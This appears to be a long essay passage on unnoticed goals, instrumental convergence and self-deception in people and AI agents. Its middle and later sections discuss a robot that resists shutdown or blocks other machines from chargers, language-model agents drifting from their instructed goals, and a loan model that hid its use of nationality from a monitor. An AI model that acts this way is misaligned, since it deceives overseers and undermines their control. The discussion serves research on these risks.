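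David Lagnado and colleagues asked people about their weights sooner. Participants learned to make predictions from several cues, and on each trial they rated how much they had relied on each cue. Newell and Shanks report strong positive correlations between these ratings and the fitted weights. Asking for the ratings did not affect the accuracy of the predictions, so it probably did not change how people made them. More recently, Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and Molly Crockett compared stated and fitted weights in choices between options with several attributes. Their results also suggest that people often know fairly well how they weighed the attributes.

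People still seem unable to report everything that the fitted weights capture, though they may recognise a description of how they decide. In two studies by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, people were remarkably good at recognising their own fitted weights among other people's. But in almost every case, the fitted weights predicted new judgements better than the stated weights did.

Explaining a preference can also change how much weight people give to different attributes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on attributes that seem likely to explain a preference, such as the colours in a painting, and neglect others that had mattered more. Their preference may then change, and the reason they state could explain the new preference even if it did not explain the old one.

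### Pursuing a goal without knowing it

People may still know their goals when they misjudge what influenced their choices. Nisbett and Wilson say that people generally know their own plans better than observers do, and that someone may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention. The stocking shoppers were trying to pick the best pair, and no one has suggested that they were wrong about that. A doctor who misjudges how much weight she gives to cholesterol still knows that she is trying to treat her patients well.

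Experiments on *goal priming* are more relevant. Researchers expose people to words connected with a goal and see whether they then behave as if they were pursuing it. In 2001, John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues gave people a word-search puzzle that contained either words such as "succeed" and "strive" or neutral words. Those who had seen the achievement words found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, the researchers told people over an intercom to stop working on a word task. More than half of those who had seen the achievement words carried on, compared with about a fifth of the others. Bargh and colleagues took this persistence as a sign that the words had activated a goal and not just a habit or an idea.

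The puzzle result need not involve a hidden goal, however. The participants had been asked to find words and knew they were trying to. Perhaps the only thing they didn't know was that the earlier words had made them try harder. Similarly, Maier's participants knew they wanted to tie the cords together but didn't know where their solution had come from.

Another of the 2001 experiments is a better test. Participants played a game in which they could keep the fish they caught or return some to a shared lake. People who had seen words about cooperation returned more. When people had been told to cooperate, their later ratings of how hard they had tried matched their behaviour. Bargh and colleagues report that the ratings of people who had only seen the words did not match theirs. If that result is sound, these players were trying to cooperate but misjudged how hard they were trying.

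The replication record is mixed. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the effect of achievement words, with 98 and then 66 participants, and found no effect. In 2016, Evan Weingarten, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 352 results from 133 studies in which people had incidentally seen words connected with a goal or an action. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen primed person would show more of the behaviour in question than a randomly chosen unprimed person about 60% of the time. The effect was stronger for goals that people valued.

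Weingarten and colleagues found little sign that selective publication had inflated their average, although statistical checks can miss it. Their result makes it likely that such words sometimes affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that every famous experiment was sound. It also concerns what people did, not what they believed about their goals. The evidence that people pursue goals without knowing it is therefore much weaker than the number of priming studies might suggest.

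Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established a significant role for an intelligent unconscious, but they warn against inferring that unconscious influences don't exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) think the review understates the evidence for such influences, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people can use information they cannot report. But they accept that the evidence is only as good as the questions researchers ask to find out what people know about their own thinking. For example, a player in the fishing game might rate herself low on cooperation and still say, if asked why she returned the fish, that she didn't want the lake to run out.

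## Instrumental goals that steer an agent without its noticing

Goal-priming experiments test for goals that people picked up minutes earlier, but a goal might also go unnoticed because it is so familiar. An agent may secure the same means every day for years, long after it has stopped thinking about what the means is for, and some agents may never have thought about it.

An unnoticed instrumental goal meets two conditions:

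1. The agent acts as it does because the act secures some means.
2. The agent's self-model contains no goal of securing that means.

The first condition rules out cases like the man who went to the gym for company, since he didn't go to lose weight. An agent with no self-model trivially meets the second condition. A more interesting case is an agent whose self-model leaves the goal out. If asked about its goals, it would give a sincere but incomplete answer. The charity director would be such an agent if she rejected mergers to keep her post without knowing that this was why.

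If an agent has no reason to lie, asking about its goals gives some evidence about the second condition. The first condition is harder to establish because most acts have several effects, and watching an agent doesn't show which of those effects it acted to produce.

### Making the act unnecessary

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can serve as a test. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

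The definition separates intended effects from side effects, even when the agent foresees both. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if he were sure that the car would burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

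An agent also intends the means to its goals. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off too early in order to fetch coffee. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that someone else guaranteed. Staying switched on is therefore one of its goals, even though its designers may have thought only about coffee.

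### The courier robot

To illustrate the test with numbers, suppose a courier robot's only final goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. Each morning it either stays near its charger or roams across the city. If its battery runs out, it delivers nothing.

| Option | Chance that the battery lasts | Parcels if it lasts | Expected parcels | Parcels with a guaranteed battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
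| Stay near the charger | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Roam | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The robot chooses the option with the higher expected number of parcels, so it stays. An engineer then fits a battery that cannot run flat. The robot now expects 10 parcels if it stays and 12 if it roams, so it roams. Staying charged was therefore one of its goals, but only as a means to more parcels.

The formal definition is slightly more demanding. Leaving out some refinements, its central condition is

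$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{Y_{\pi}}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative it could have followed, and $U$ is the agent's utility. The left side is what the agent can expect from its actual policy. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative if the outcome $Y$ turned out just as it would have under the actual policy. Staying near the charger keeps the robot charged 90% of the time, so the calculation gives roaming the same 90%. Roaming is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 parcels. This is more than the 9 it can expect from staying, so the condition holds.

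This calculation doesn't require the robot to represent its own intention. The robot needs estimates of how long its battery will last and how many parcels it will deliver, but it need never have thought "I want to stay charged". It also doesn't have to imagine having a guaranteed battery, because the investigator makes that comparison. Ward and colleagues do base their main definition on the agent's beliefs, but these are beliefs about what its actions will cause.

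Suppose the designers also gave the robot a description of itself with a single entry, "I deliver parcels." The robot would meet both conditions for an unnoticed instrumental goal. The description would be true, but someone who relied on it might not expect the robot to block another machine from reaching the last free charger.

A second robot also stays near its charger, but only out of habit. It learned its route when the roads out of the depot were closed and has repeated it since. It would still stay near the charger if an engineer guaranteed that its battery would never run out. Staying there keeps it charged, but that isn't why it stays. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them.

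### Using the test on real systems

Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents that play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent only on levels where the coin was at the far right. This agent kept running to the end of the level even when they put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not why it ran. They trained another agent on levels with coins in many different places. This agent no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was one of its goals.

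They also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had, it moved on to hints about bananas. Getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal by their test, but GPT-4 had stated it openly. An agent's response to a guarantee can show what goal it was pursuing, but not whether it had noticed that goal.

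The test can miss a goal if the agent doesn't know about the guarantee. A courier robot with a new battery would stay near its charger if it still believed that the battery could run flat. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test and their belief-based definition agree if the agent makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but few real agents meet both conditions.

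An agent may also have several reasons for one act. A director who wanted to protect both her post and her reputation might reject a merger even if her post were safe. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. This set can be found in a small model, but Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

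### A means that outlives its purpose

Many means start as deliberate choices and become habits. A father who works late every night may have first decided to do so because his children needed the money. After a few years, he keeps working from the afternoon into the evening without having to think about it. As long as the children still need the money, nothing prompts him to reconsider.

A habit can still serve a goal. If the translator would stop answering the agency so quickly once her income was secure, she has had an instrumental goal without noticing it, even if her replies feel automatic. If she would keep answering just as quickly, she is more like the second courier robot.

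Ward and colleagues' definition does not separate final goals from instrumental ones, since an agent intends to cause both, but guaranteeing an outcome can also help tell them apart. The father's children now have jobs, which nearly guarantees the end that his work once served. He still works late, so he is probably no longer doing it for them. Offering him the same pay for going home at five would test whether he is doing it for the money. If he accepts, he still wants the money for some purpose, or has come to want it for its own sake. If he keeps working late, he may be acting from habit, or he may prefer the office to an empty house.

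In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the word *intrinsification* for the possibility that an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues looked for early signs of it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave language models the role of portfolio manager at an invented firm, with the stated goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a step towards that goal, the models first had to maximise profit until they met a set target.

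This first phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. The researchers decided when it ended and made sure that by then at least 95% of the agent's holdings were in stocks that suited the profit goal. The agent then had ten quarters to return to reducing emissions. It had explicit instructions to sell the high-emission stocks in this second phase.

Arike and colleagues compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. They scored the differences from 0 to 1 in two ways:

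- Drift through action measured how much less of its budget the agent invested in low-emission stocks. Investing 60% where the comparison agent invested 80% gave a score of 0.2.
- Drift through inaction measured how much more of its portfolio the agent left in high-emission stocks.

They tested four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs. It showed notable drift through inaction (a score of 0.72) only when messages pressing it to keep favouring profit followed a 64-quarter profit phase. The other three drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without such messages. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

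These agents had already reached the profit target, so an agent that wanted profit only as a means should have switched. Those that didn't resemble the father whose children have left home. But the experiments don't show that the agents were unaware of what they were pursuing. When the researchers asked each agent at the end what goal it was generally following, the answers largely matched its conduct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most of its runs. Without the pressing messages, a drifted answer was nearly always a mixture of profit and low emissions. An agent that says it wants both, and invests accordingly, has departed from its instructions but described its current behaviour fairly well.

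The agents may not have been pursuing profit. In one variation, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' messages and actions from the profit phase with meaningless strings of characters. The more of these strings an agent had seen, the worse it did afterwards. The models that had drifted most in the main experiment also tended to get worse the most, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. In another variation, they kept the portfolio unchanged but erased the earlier conversation, and drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. This suggests that the agents were partly continuing a pattern in the conversation, and an agent can continue a pattern of meaningless strings without pursuing a goal.

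The study is therefore better evidence that behaviour can outlast its purpose than that agents acquire goals without noticing. The researchers also warn that their simulation is too simple for comparing later and stronger models.

### A means under another name

An agent can also think often about a means without recognising what kind of means it is. Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that whether a means serves an agent's objectives is a fact about the world, so an agent that reasons well in general may find and use that fact without ever describing the means in a way that reveals its kind.

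A head of department might ask her staff to copy her into every email to prevent misunderstandings, sign every invoice herself to prevent errors, and sit on every hiring panel to keep standards consistent. Each measure solves a real problem but also increases her control over the department. She would be surprised to hear that she was seeking control, because she has thought only about solving those problems.

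Her control may be just a side effect, as the loss of Alice's car was for Bob. One could find out by solving the problems in some other way. If new software prevented the misunderstandings and she happily stopped reading everyone's emails, she had wanted what she said she wanted. If she found a new reason to be copied in, and another to keep checking the invoices when someone else offered to do it, a desire for control would better explain her choices.

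But a person can intend an outcome under one description and not under another. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis intended to kill his uncle, but not by running over a pedestrian, because he didn't know they were the same man. Likewise, control can be one of the manager's goals only if something in her thinking keeps track of it. She might do this without using the word "control", for example by feeling that things go better when she is involved.

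If so, her self-model contains the goal in some form, since she would agree that she likes to be involved. But she doesn't realize that being involved in everything amounts to controlling the department. Whether this counts as an unnoticed goal depends on how much an agent must understand about a goal to have noticed it. Her staff would reasonably say that she hadn't noticed it, because she would deny the description that predicts what she will do next.

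The same difficulty affects a test of GPT-4 by Ward and colleagues. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, their test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that it may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named C-4, in which case it was in the same position as Louis. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have led it to put avoiding harm before being helpful. Its replies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

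The manager described her measures neutrally because each one did solve a problem. But people may also choose neutral descriptions because the truth is unwelcome, and such self-deception is another way a goal can go unnoticed.

### When the agent never reasoned about the means

The father once knew why he worked late, and the manager thought hard about her measures, but other agents pursue a means without ever having worked out what it is good for. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, discusses people's taste for sugar and fat. These foods were scarce for most of human history, and people who liked them tended to have more surviving children. This explains why people have the taste, but someone eating ice cream today is not thinking about surviving children and does not need to know about the connection to enjoy it.

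Yudkowsky compares the taste for sugar to a screwdriver, whose purpose, like that of the blue-minimising robot, was in its designer's mind. A cross-head screwdriver will not change its shape to fit a slotted screw. Similarly, people still crave sugar when it harms them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who point out that natural selection cannot adjust one individual's behaviour to suit that individual's situation. If taste buds aimed at reproduction, a person with too many calories and too few vitamins might start to find lettuce delicious.

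Selection doesn't have to fix every step of a behaviour, however. Scott Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how evolution first produced simple responses, such as growing towards light, and later produced drives such as hunger, which animals had to find their own ways to satisfy. Evolution gave Alexander hunger, and he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. He can explain why he opened the fridge, but no reasoning of his own led him to want food.

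An animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter. Many bitter berries are poisonous, and animals that swallowed them tended to die. The taste now makes the animal reject the berry before the poison can kill it, and the animal needs no concept of poison. Donald Campbell called drives and sensations that work this way "vicarious selectors", a term Heylighen (2026) also uses in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen thinks most human values are also implicit, meaning that people use them to make decisions without being aware of it.

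Training may have a similar effect on artificial systems. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term *mesa-optimiser* for a system produced by training that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They pointed out that this objective might differ from the one its designers used to train it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful during training because they opened chests, but the agent could learn to collect them without representing that connection. The agent and the game were both simple, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied surroundings.

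### Is it a goal or only a function?

One can object that a person who wants sugar has no hidden instrumental goal. He does not eat it in order to reproduce, so it is not a means to anything he wants. His taste for sugar has a function, just as his heart's function is to pump blood, but we would not say that his heart has a goal.

The objection is right about reproduction. A study of grief shows that it would be misleading to treat a feeling's history as the aim of the person who has it. Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*, collected ratings of how intensely parents could be expected to grieve for sons and daughters who died at different ages. The ratings tracked the children's reproductive value, roughly the number of offspring a person of that age can still expect to have, more closely than their age. The ratings also fitted the reproductive values of the !Kung, a people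 of southern Africa who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering, better than those of British Columbia, where the researchers worked.

Crawford and colleagues measured the grief that people expected parents to feel, not the parents' grief itself. Even if real grief follows the same pattern, which reproduction may help explain, bereaved parents grieve for their child and not for the loss of future grandchildren. Nobody would expect them to stop grieving on learning that the child had been infertile, or to take comfort in a guarantee of many descendants through their other children.

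Natural selection can give an agent goals as well as functions. A thirsty man who tries a tap, a shop and a neighbour's door has the goal of getting a drink, even though natural selection gave him his thirst. A heart has only the function of moving blood, because it does not look for other ways to do it. People also get goals from parents, teachers and advertisements, and we still regard those goals as theirs.

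A disposition that natural selection produced may also give a person a means to something he himself wants. Suppose a man wants to live to a great age and avoids ladders because heights frighten him. Avoiding falls helps him live longer, whether or not he has ever thought about the connection. If he climbs calmly once he trusts his safety harness, he was avoiding falls, though he may never have thought of that as one of his goals. If he is still too frightened to climb in a harness he trusts completely, he is avoiding the height itself. He then has an instrumental directive that usually protects him, but his fear doesn't depend on whether he is safe.

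In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends always come from their design, training and use rather than from the systems themselves. This follows Aristotle, who thought that artefacts have no ends of their own. A wooden bed, for example, burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie explains the instrumental goals of AI systems by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning that certain conditions must hold if an end is to be achieved. If a robot is to deliver parcels, it must have electricity. Fourie adds that similar behaviour can also arise by accident, when a system's training, inputs and surroundings combine in a way that nobody intended.

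This explains why designers who give an agent one goal should expect it to have others. But it does not distinguish the two courier robots. Both need electricity to deliver parcels, but only one stays near the charger for that reason. To call staying charged a robot's goal, we need evidence that its behaviour depends on whether it will stay charged, however that dependence arose.

### Means that serve almost any goal

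Some means are useful for so many purposes that we might predict an agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goals. Steve Omohundro defended a version of this idea, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of it in 2012. According to Bostrom, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue several of the same means, because these make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. One of the usual examples is staying in existence since, as Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Others are keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources and information.

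The thesis does not require the agent to be aware of these goals. Whether a means serves an end depends on the world, and an agent may come to pursue the means through planning, habit, selection or training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal version that does not involve awareness. He represents an agent's final goals as a utility for each possible outcome. He then assumes that these utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which options an agent would probably choose.

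Suppose, for example, that one option lets an agent choose later between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, while the other commits it to Lima. If each city is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will prefer the first option two times out of three. Among many such agents, most will therefore keep their options open.

But an agent that chooses the first option because it wants to see Rome doesn't have the goal of keeping its options open. If someone guaranteed it the trip to Rome, it wouldn't care whether it could still go to Oslo. It would have that goal if it didn't yet know which city it would prefer, because being able to choose would be worth something to it. So when many agents tend to keep their options open, they can seem to share a hidden goal that none of them has.

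Recent criticism of the thesis mostly questions whether agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement combines a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals with a claim about what agents are likely to do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents usually have several goals, and they may reject a means to one because it conflicts with another.

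Thorstad mainly addresses the argument that AI systems will seek power and thereby cause a catastrophe for humanity. That argument depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems he examines establish this claim. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer, and it answered that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about its goals, because a system's answer to such a question may not reflect what would steer it.

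Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he admits is a substantive assumption, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. But we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, it is hard to say whether an orchard or a library would give someone more power without knowing whether she means to sell fruit or write a history. The thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

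Heylighen rejects the thesis altogether. He argues that so many factors interact in any realistic situation that no physical system could calculate the value of every outcome, so no agent could be the kind of maximiser the thesis assumes. This may be a good objection to the claim that an agent could work everything out from a single final goal. But the animal that spits out the bitter berry protects itself without calculating anything. If selection can give an animal a disposition to secure a widely useful means whose value it cannot reason about, the difficulty of the calculation does not rule out such dispositions in other agents. That difficulty does give some reason to expect the dispositions to be crude and the agents to be unable to explain them.

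Heylighen also argues that language models lack a drive to preserve themselves, because they take their goals from users' prompts and, unlike living things, don't have to maintain themselves. The berry example doesn't address this separate argument. Training has sometimes made a means attractive to an artificial agent, as it did with the keys, but experiments are needed to determine whether it has given language models a disposition to protect themselves.

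An agent trying to understand itself also needs to distinguish what would be useful to it from what it is pursuing. A person may realise that money would help her without pursuing it, or pursue it without ever thinking about it, so she should treat the convergent means as possibilities to check. The charity director's trustees could guarantee her an equally good post whatever happened to the charity. If she then began to judge mergers by what they would do for the clients, she and the trustees would have good evidence that keeping her post had been one of her goals.

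## Self-deception and the biases that protect a goal from examination

The trustees' guarantee might show that the charity director had been protecting her post, but she may not want to know that. She has built her reputation, and probably her self-respect, on serving her clients, so she has a motive to avoid or misread evidence about what she is pursuing. The translator, by contrast, has little to lose by finding out why she keeps her Fridays free.

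### Lying, self-deception and ignorance

Three hypothetical directors, Ruth, Ingrid and Maya, each reject a merger to keep their jobs and tell the trustees that it would harm clients. Ruth is lying, Ingrid is deceiving herself, and Maya is sincerely ignorant of her motive.

| Director | What she believes | What sustains her explanation | Her likely response to the record of her past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
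| Ruth | She is protecting her post | It is useful to her | She looks for a better story |
| Ingrid | She is protecting the clients | She wants it to be true, and this biases how she treats the evidence | She finds fault with the record |
| Maya | She is protecting the clients | She has never seen evidence against it | She is surprised and changes her mind |

The last column is only a rough guide, since Maya might have good grounds for disputing the record, and Ingrid might give in if the record were overwhelming. According to *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013), calling someone self-deceived is meant to convey that her false belief does not come merely from stupidity or a lack of information.

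A director could also be wilfully ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Richard Holton's example of someone who readily admits to ignoring certain facts because they would undermine a cherished belief. A director who said "I'd rather not look into why I vote as I do" would understand something about herself that Ingrid does not.

Whether these directors are deceiving the trustees depends on what "deceive" means. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) recalls honestly but wrongly telling his son that some keys were on his desk. He deceived his son in the weak sense of causing him to believe something false, and all three directors deceive the trustees in that sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, defined as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief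 in someone else in order to achieve something. Only Ruth is clearly doing that. Maya has made an honest mistake. Ingrid isn't trying to make the trustees believe anything she thinks is false, though her own motives helped to produce her mistake.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is deceiving anyone strategically. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response. They also discuss an AI model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model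 learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to conceal its use of nationality, or it may have acquired a habit of criticising those applicants. We can't tell which from the summaries alone. Likewise, to show that an agent's false report about its goal is strategic deception, we need evidence that the agent gives the report because of what it expects others to believe.

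### How can anyone deceive herself?

If self-deception worked like Ruth's lie, Ingrid would have to know that she was protecting her post and make herself believe that she wasn't. This raises the puzzles of how she could hold contradictory beliefs at once and how she could carry out a plan to mislead herself without seeing through it.

Forgetting could solve both puzzles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget doing so. When investigators question her a year later, she believes her own forgeries and thinks she is innocent. But self-deception often happens much faster. A philosopher may persuade herself that her article is excellent while she is reading accurate criticisms of it.

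Davidson thought that the mind could keep contradictory beliefs apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that he distinguished believing two contradictory propositions from believing a single contradiction. Ingrid could believe both that she is protecting her post and that she isn't, provided that she never put the two beliefs together. On this account, recognizing the unwelcome truth motivates her to believe the opposite. Davidson said only that her mind is "not wholly integrated", and denied that this divides her into two agents.

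Mele thinks that most self-deception needs neither a divided mind nor an intention to deceive. On his account, someone deceives herself in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold:

1. The belief is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats evidence that bears on it.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not through some freakish chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

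Mele gives the example of Don, who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his paper. Don reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood a crucial point. Weeks later, in a calmer mood, he sees that they were right. His hope affected how he first read the comments, but he never believed that the paper was bad and then set out to believe that it was good. People are prone to many biases that involve no motive, such as noticing evidence for a hypothesis more readily than evidence against it. Mele argues that a wish can set off these biases without the person intending it.

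He supports this with an experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated with breast cancer. Among the women, heavy caffeine consumers were less convinced than light consumers. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the article described only modest dangers, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. This is good evidence that a threat can make people more sceptical, whether or not they intend it to, but the experiment tested beliefs about a disease rather than people's beliefs about their own goals.

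An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky comes closer to showing a false belief about a goal. They asked people to keep a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. They then told some that high tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and told others that low tolerance did. On a second trial, people tended to shift their tolerance in the direction that suggested good health, though most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many who denied trying also believed, without being aware of the belief, that they had tried.

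Mele objects that the results can be explained without this hidden belief. People needed only to want a healthy heart and to believe that a change in their tolerance would be a sign of one. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she longs for her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. Ann is convinced that she enrolled only because she wants to be a lawyer, and she has no contrary belief, conscious or unconscious. If such a case is possible, which seems hard to deny, an investigator could search all of Ann's beliefs about herself without finding the goal that led her to enrol.

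### Is biased thinking enough?

Mele's critics ask why people don't deceive themselves about everything they strongly want to be true. He answers that whether they do depends on how bad a mistake seems to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to learn that its producer exploits farmers. He would need a lot of evidence to be convinced, because he would hate to give up the chocolate for nothing. If he worked for an organisation that campaigned for fair trade, he would need much less, because being wrong about his own chocolate would embarrass him. The critics reply that two people with the same wishes and the same fear of error may still differ in whether they deceive themselves. That is true, but an intention to deceive oneself would also need explaining, since people don't form one whenever it would comfort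 them.

A harder case for Mele is Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. She hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her, and an email about her performance fills her with dread. She seems to know already that she is doing badly. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to explain her behaviour. Some philosophers accept this, but others think in extreme cases the person's conduct makes sense only if she believes what she denies.

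Mele's account explains ordinary cases better because it uses only processes that Kunda and others have observed, though Davidson's may still fit some people like Ellen. The difference affects what would help someone discover her goal. If the truth is somewhere in Ingrid's mind, she might find it by being more honest with herself. On Mele's account it may not be there, so she would have to work it out from evidence she has so far misread.

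If the threat to her post biased Ingrid's reading of the merger proposal, that alone could give her a false belief about her motive, even if she didn't misread any evidence about herself.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people hide the truth from themselves because this makes it easier to hide from others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, develop the idea. Applied to motives, the argument runs as follows:

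1. People can gain by misleading others about what they are after.
2. Others try to detect this, and a deceiver who is caught may suffer for it.
3. People who knowingly deceive give themselves away by certain cues.
4. People who aren't conscious of the truth don't show these cues.
5. Natural selection has therefore favoured a tendency to keep such truths out of consciousness.

Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers on three of the cues to deception. Liars may be nervous about being caught. They may try so hard to control their nervousness that they seem rehearsed. They have to suppress the truth while inventing a plausible falsehood, which is mentally demanding. In his chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers says this mental effort seems to be the most important cue. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception may reduce the punishment if others discover the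 truth, and that it lets people show more confidence than they should have.

"Deception and Self-Deception", by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), is probably the best experimental test of the idea. In two experiments, a total of 688 participants first did a difficult mental task. Half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When the researchers privately asked all the participants how well they thought they had done, those who expected to do the convincing were more overconfident. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence with partly random feedback, and this made them more persuasive.

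These results support the claim that people inflate their view of themselves when they have someone to persuade, and that believing in themselves helps them do it. But the participants judged their performance, not their motives. A man might overrate his test score before an interview and still know that he wants the job for the money. The experiments also can't show why people evolved to behave this way.

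Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. The third premise matters only if people notice the cues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that they are poor at detecting lies. It also cites data suggesting that people see heavy self-deceivers as less trustworthy, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Others object that someone who didn't care about the truth could persuade people just as well without losing track of the facts. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception may be a by-product of other features of the mind rather than a trait that selection favoured for its own sake.

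In *Self-deception*, Bandura (2011) raises an old objection to von Hippel and Trivers, that people cannot deceive themselves into believing something they know to be false. Von Hippel and Trivers think the mind can do this by separating conscious processes from unconscious ones. Mele offers Trivers an easier explanation, in which the self-deceived person never forms the true belief and so has nothing to hide, whereas an unconscious belief might produce telltale signs. In one set of experiments, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim found that people who failed to identify a recording of their own voice still showed bodily responses associated with recognising it. Gur and Sackeim took this as evidence of an unconscious true belief. If they were right, signs of such a belief could expose a deceiver. Mele doubts that the responses show any belief, since the body may react to a familiar voice before the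 mind has identified it.

Trivers's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why sincere self-flattery can be useful than as a history of how it evolved. But it suggests looking for false beliefs about goals that others would resist, since a person has more to gain from hiding such an ambition than from hiding a taste for sweets. The more reason her colleagues would have to object to a goal, the less her sincerity should reassure them.

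### The bias blind spot

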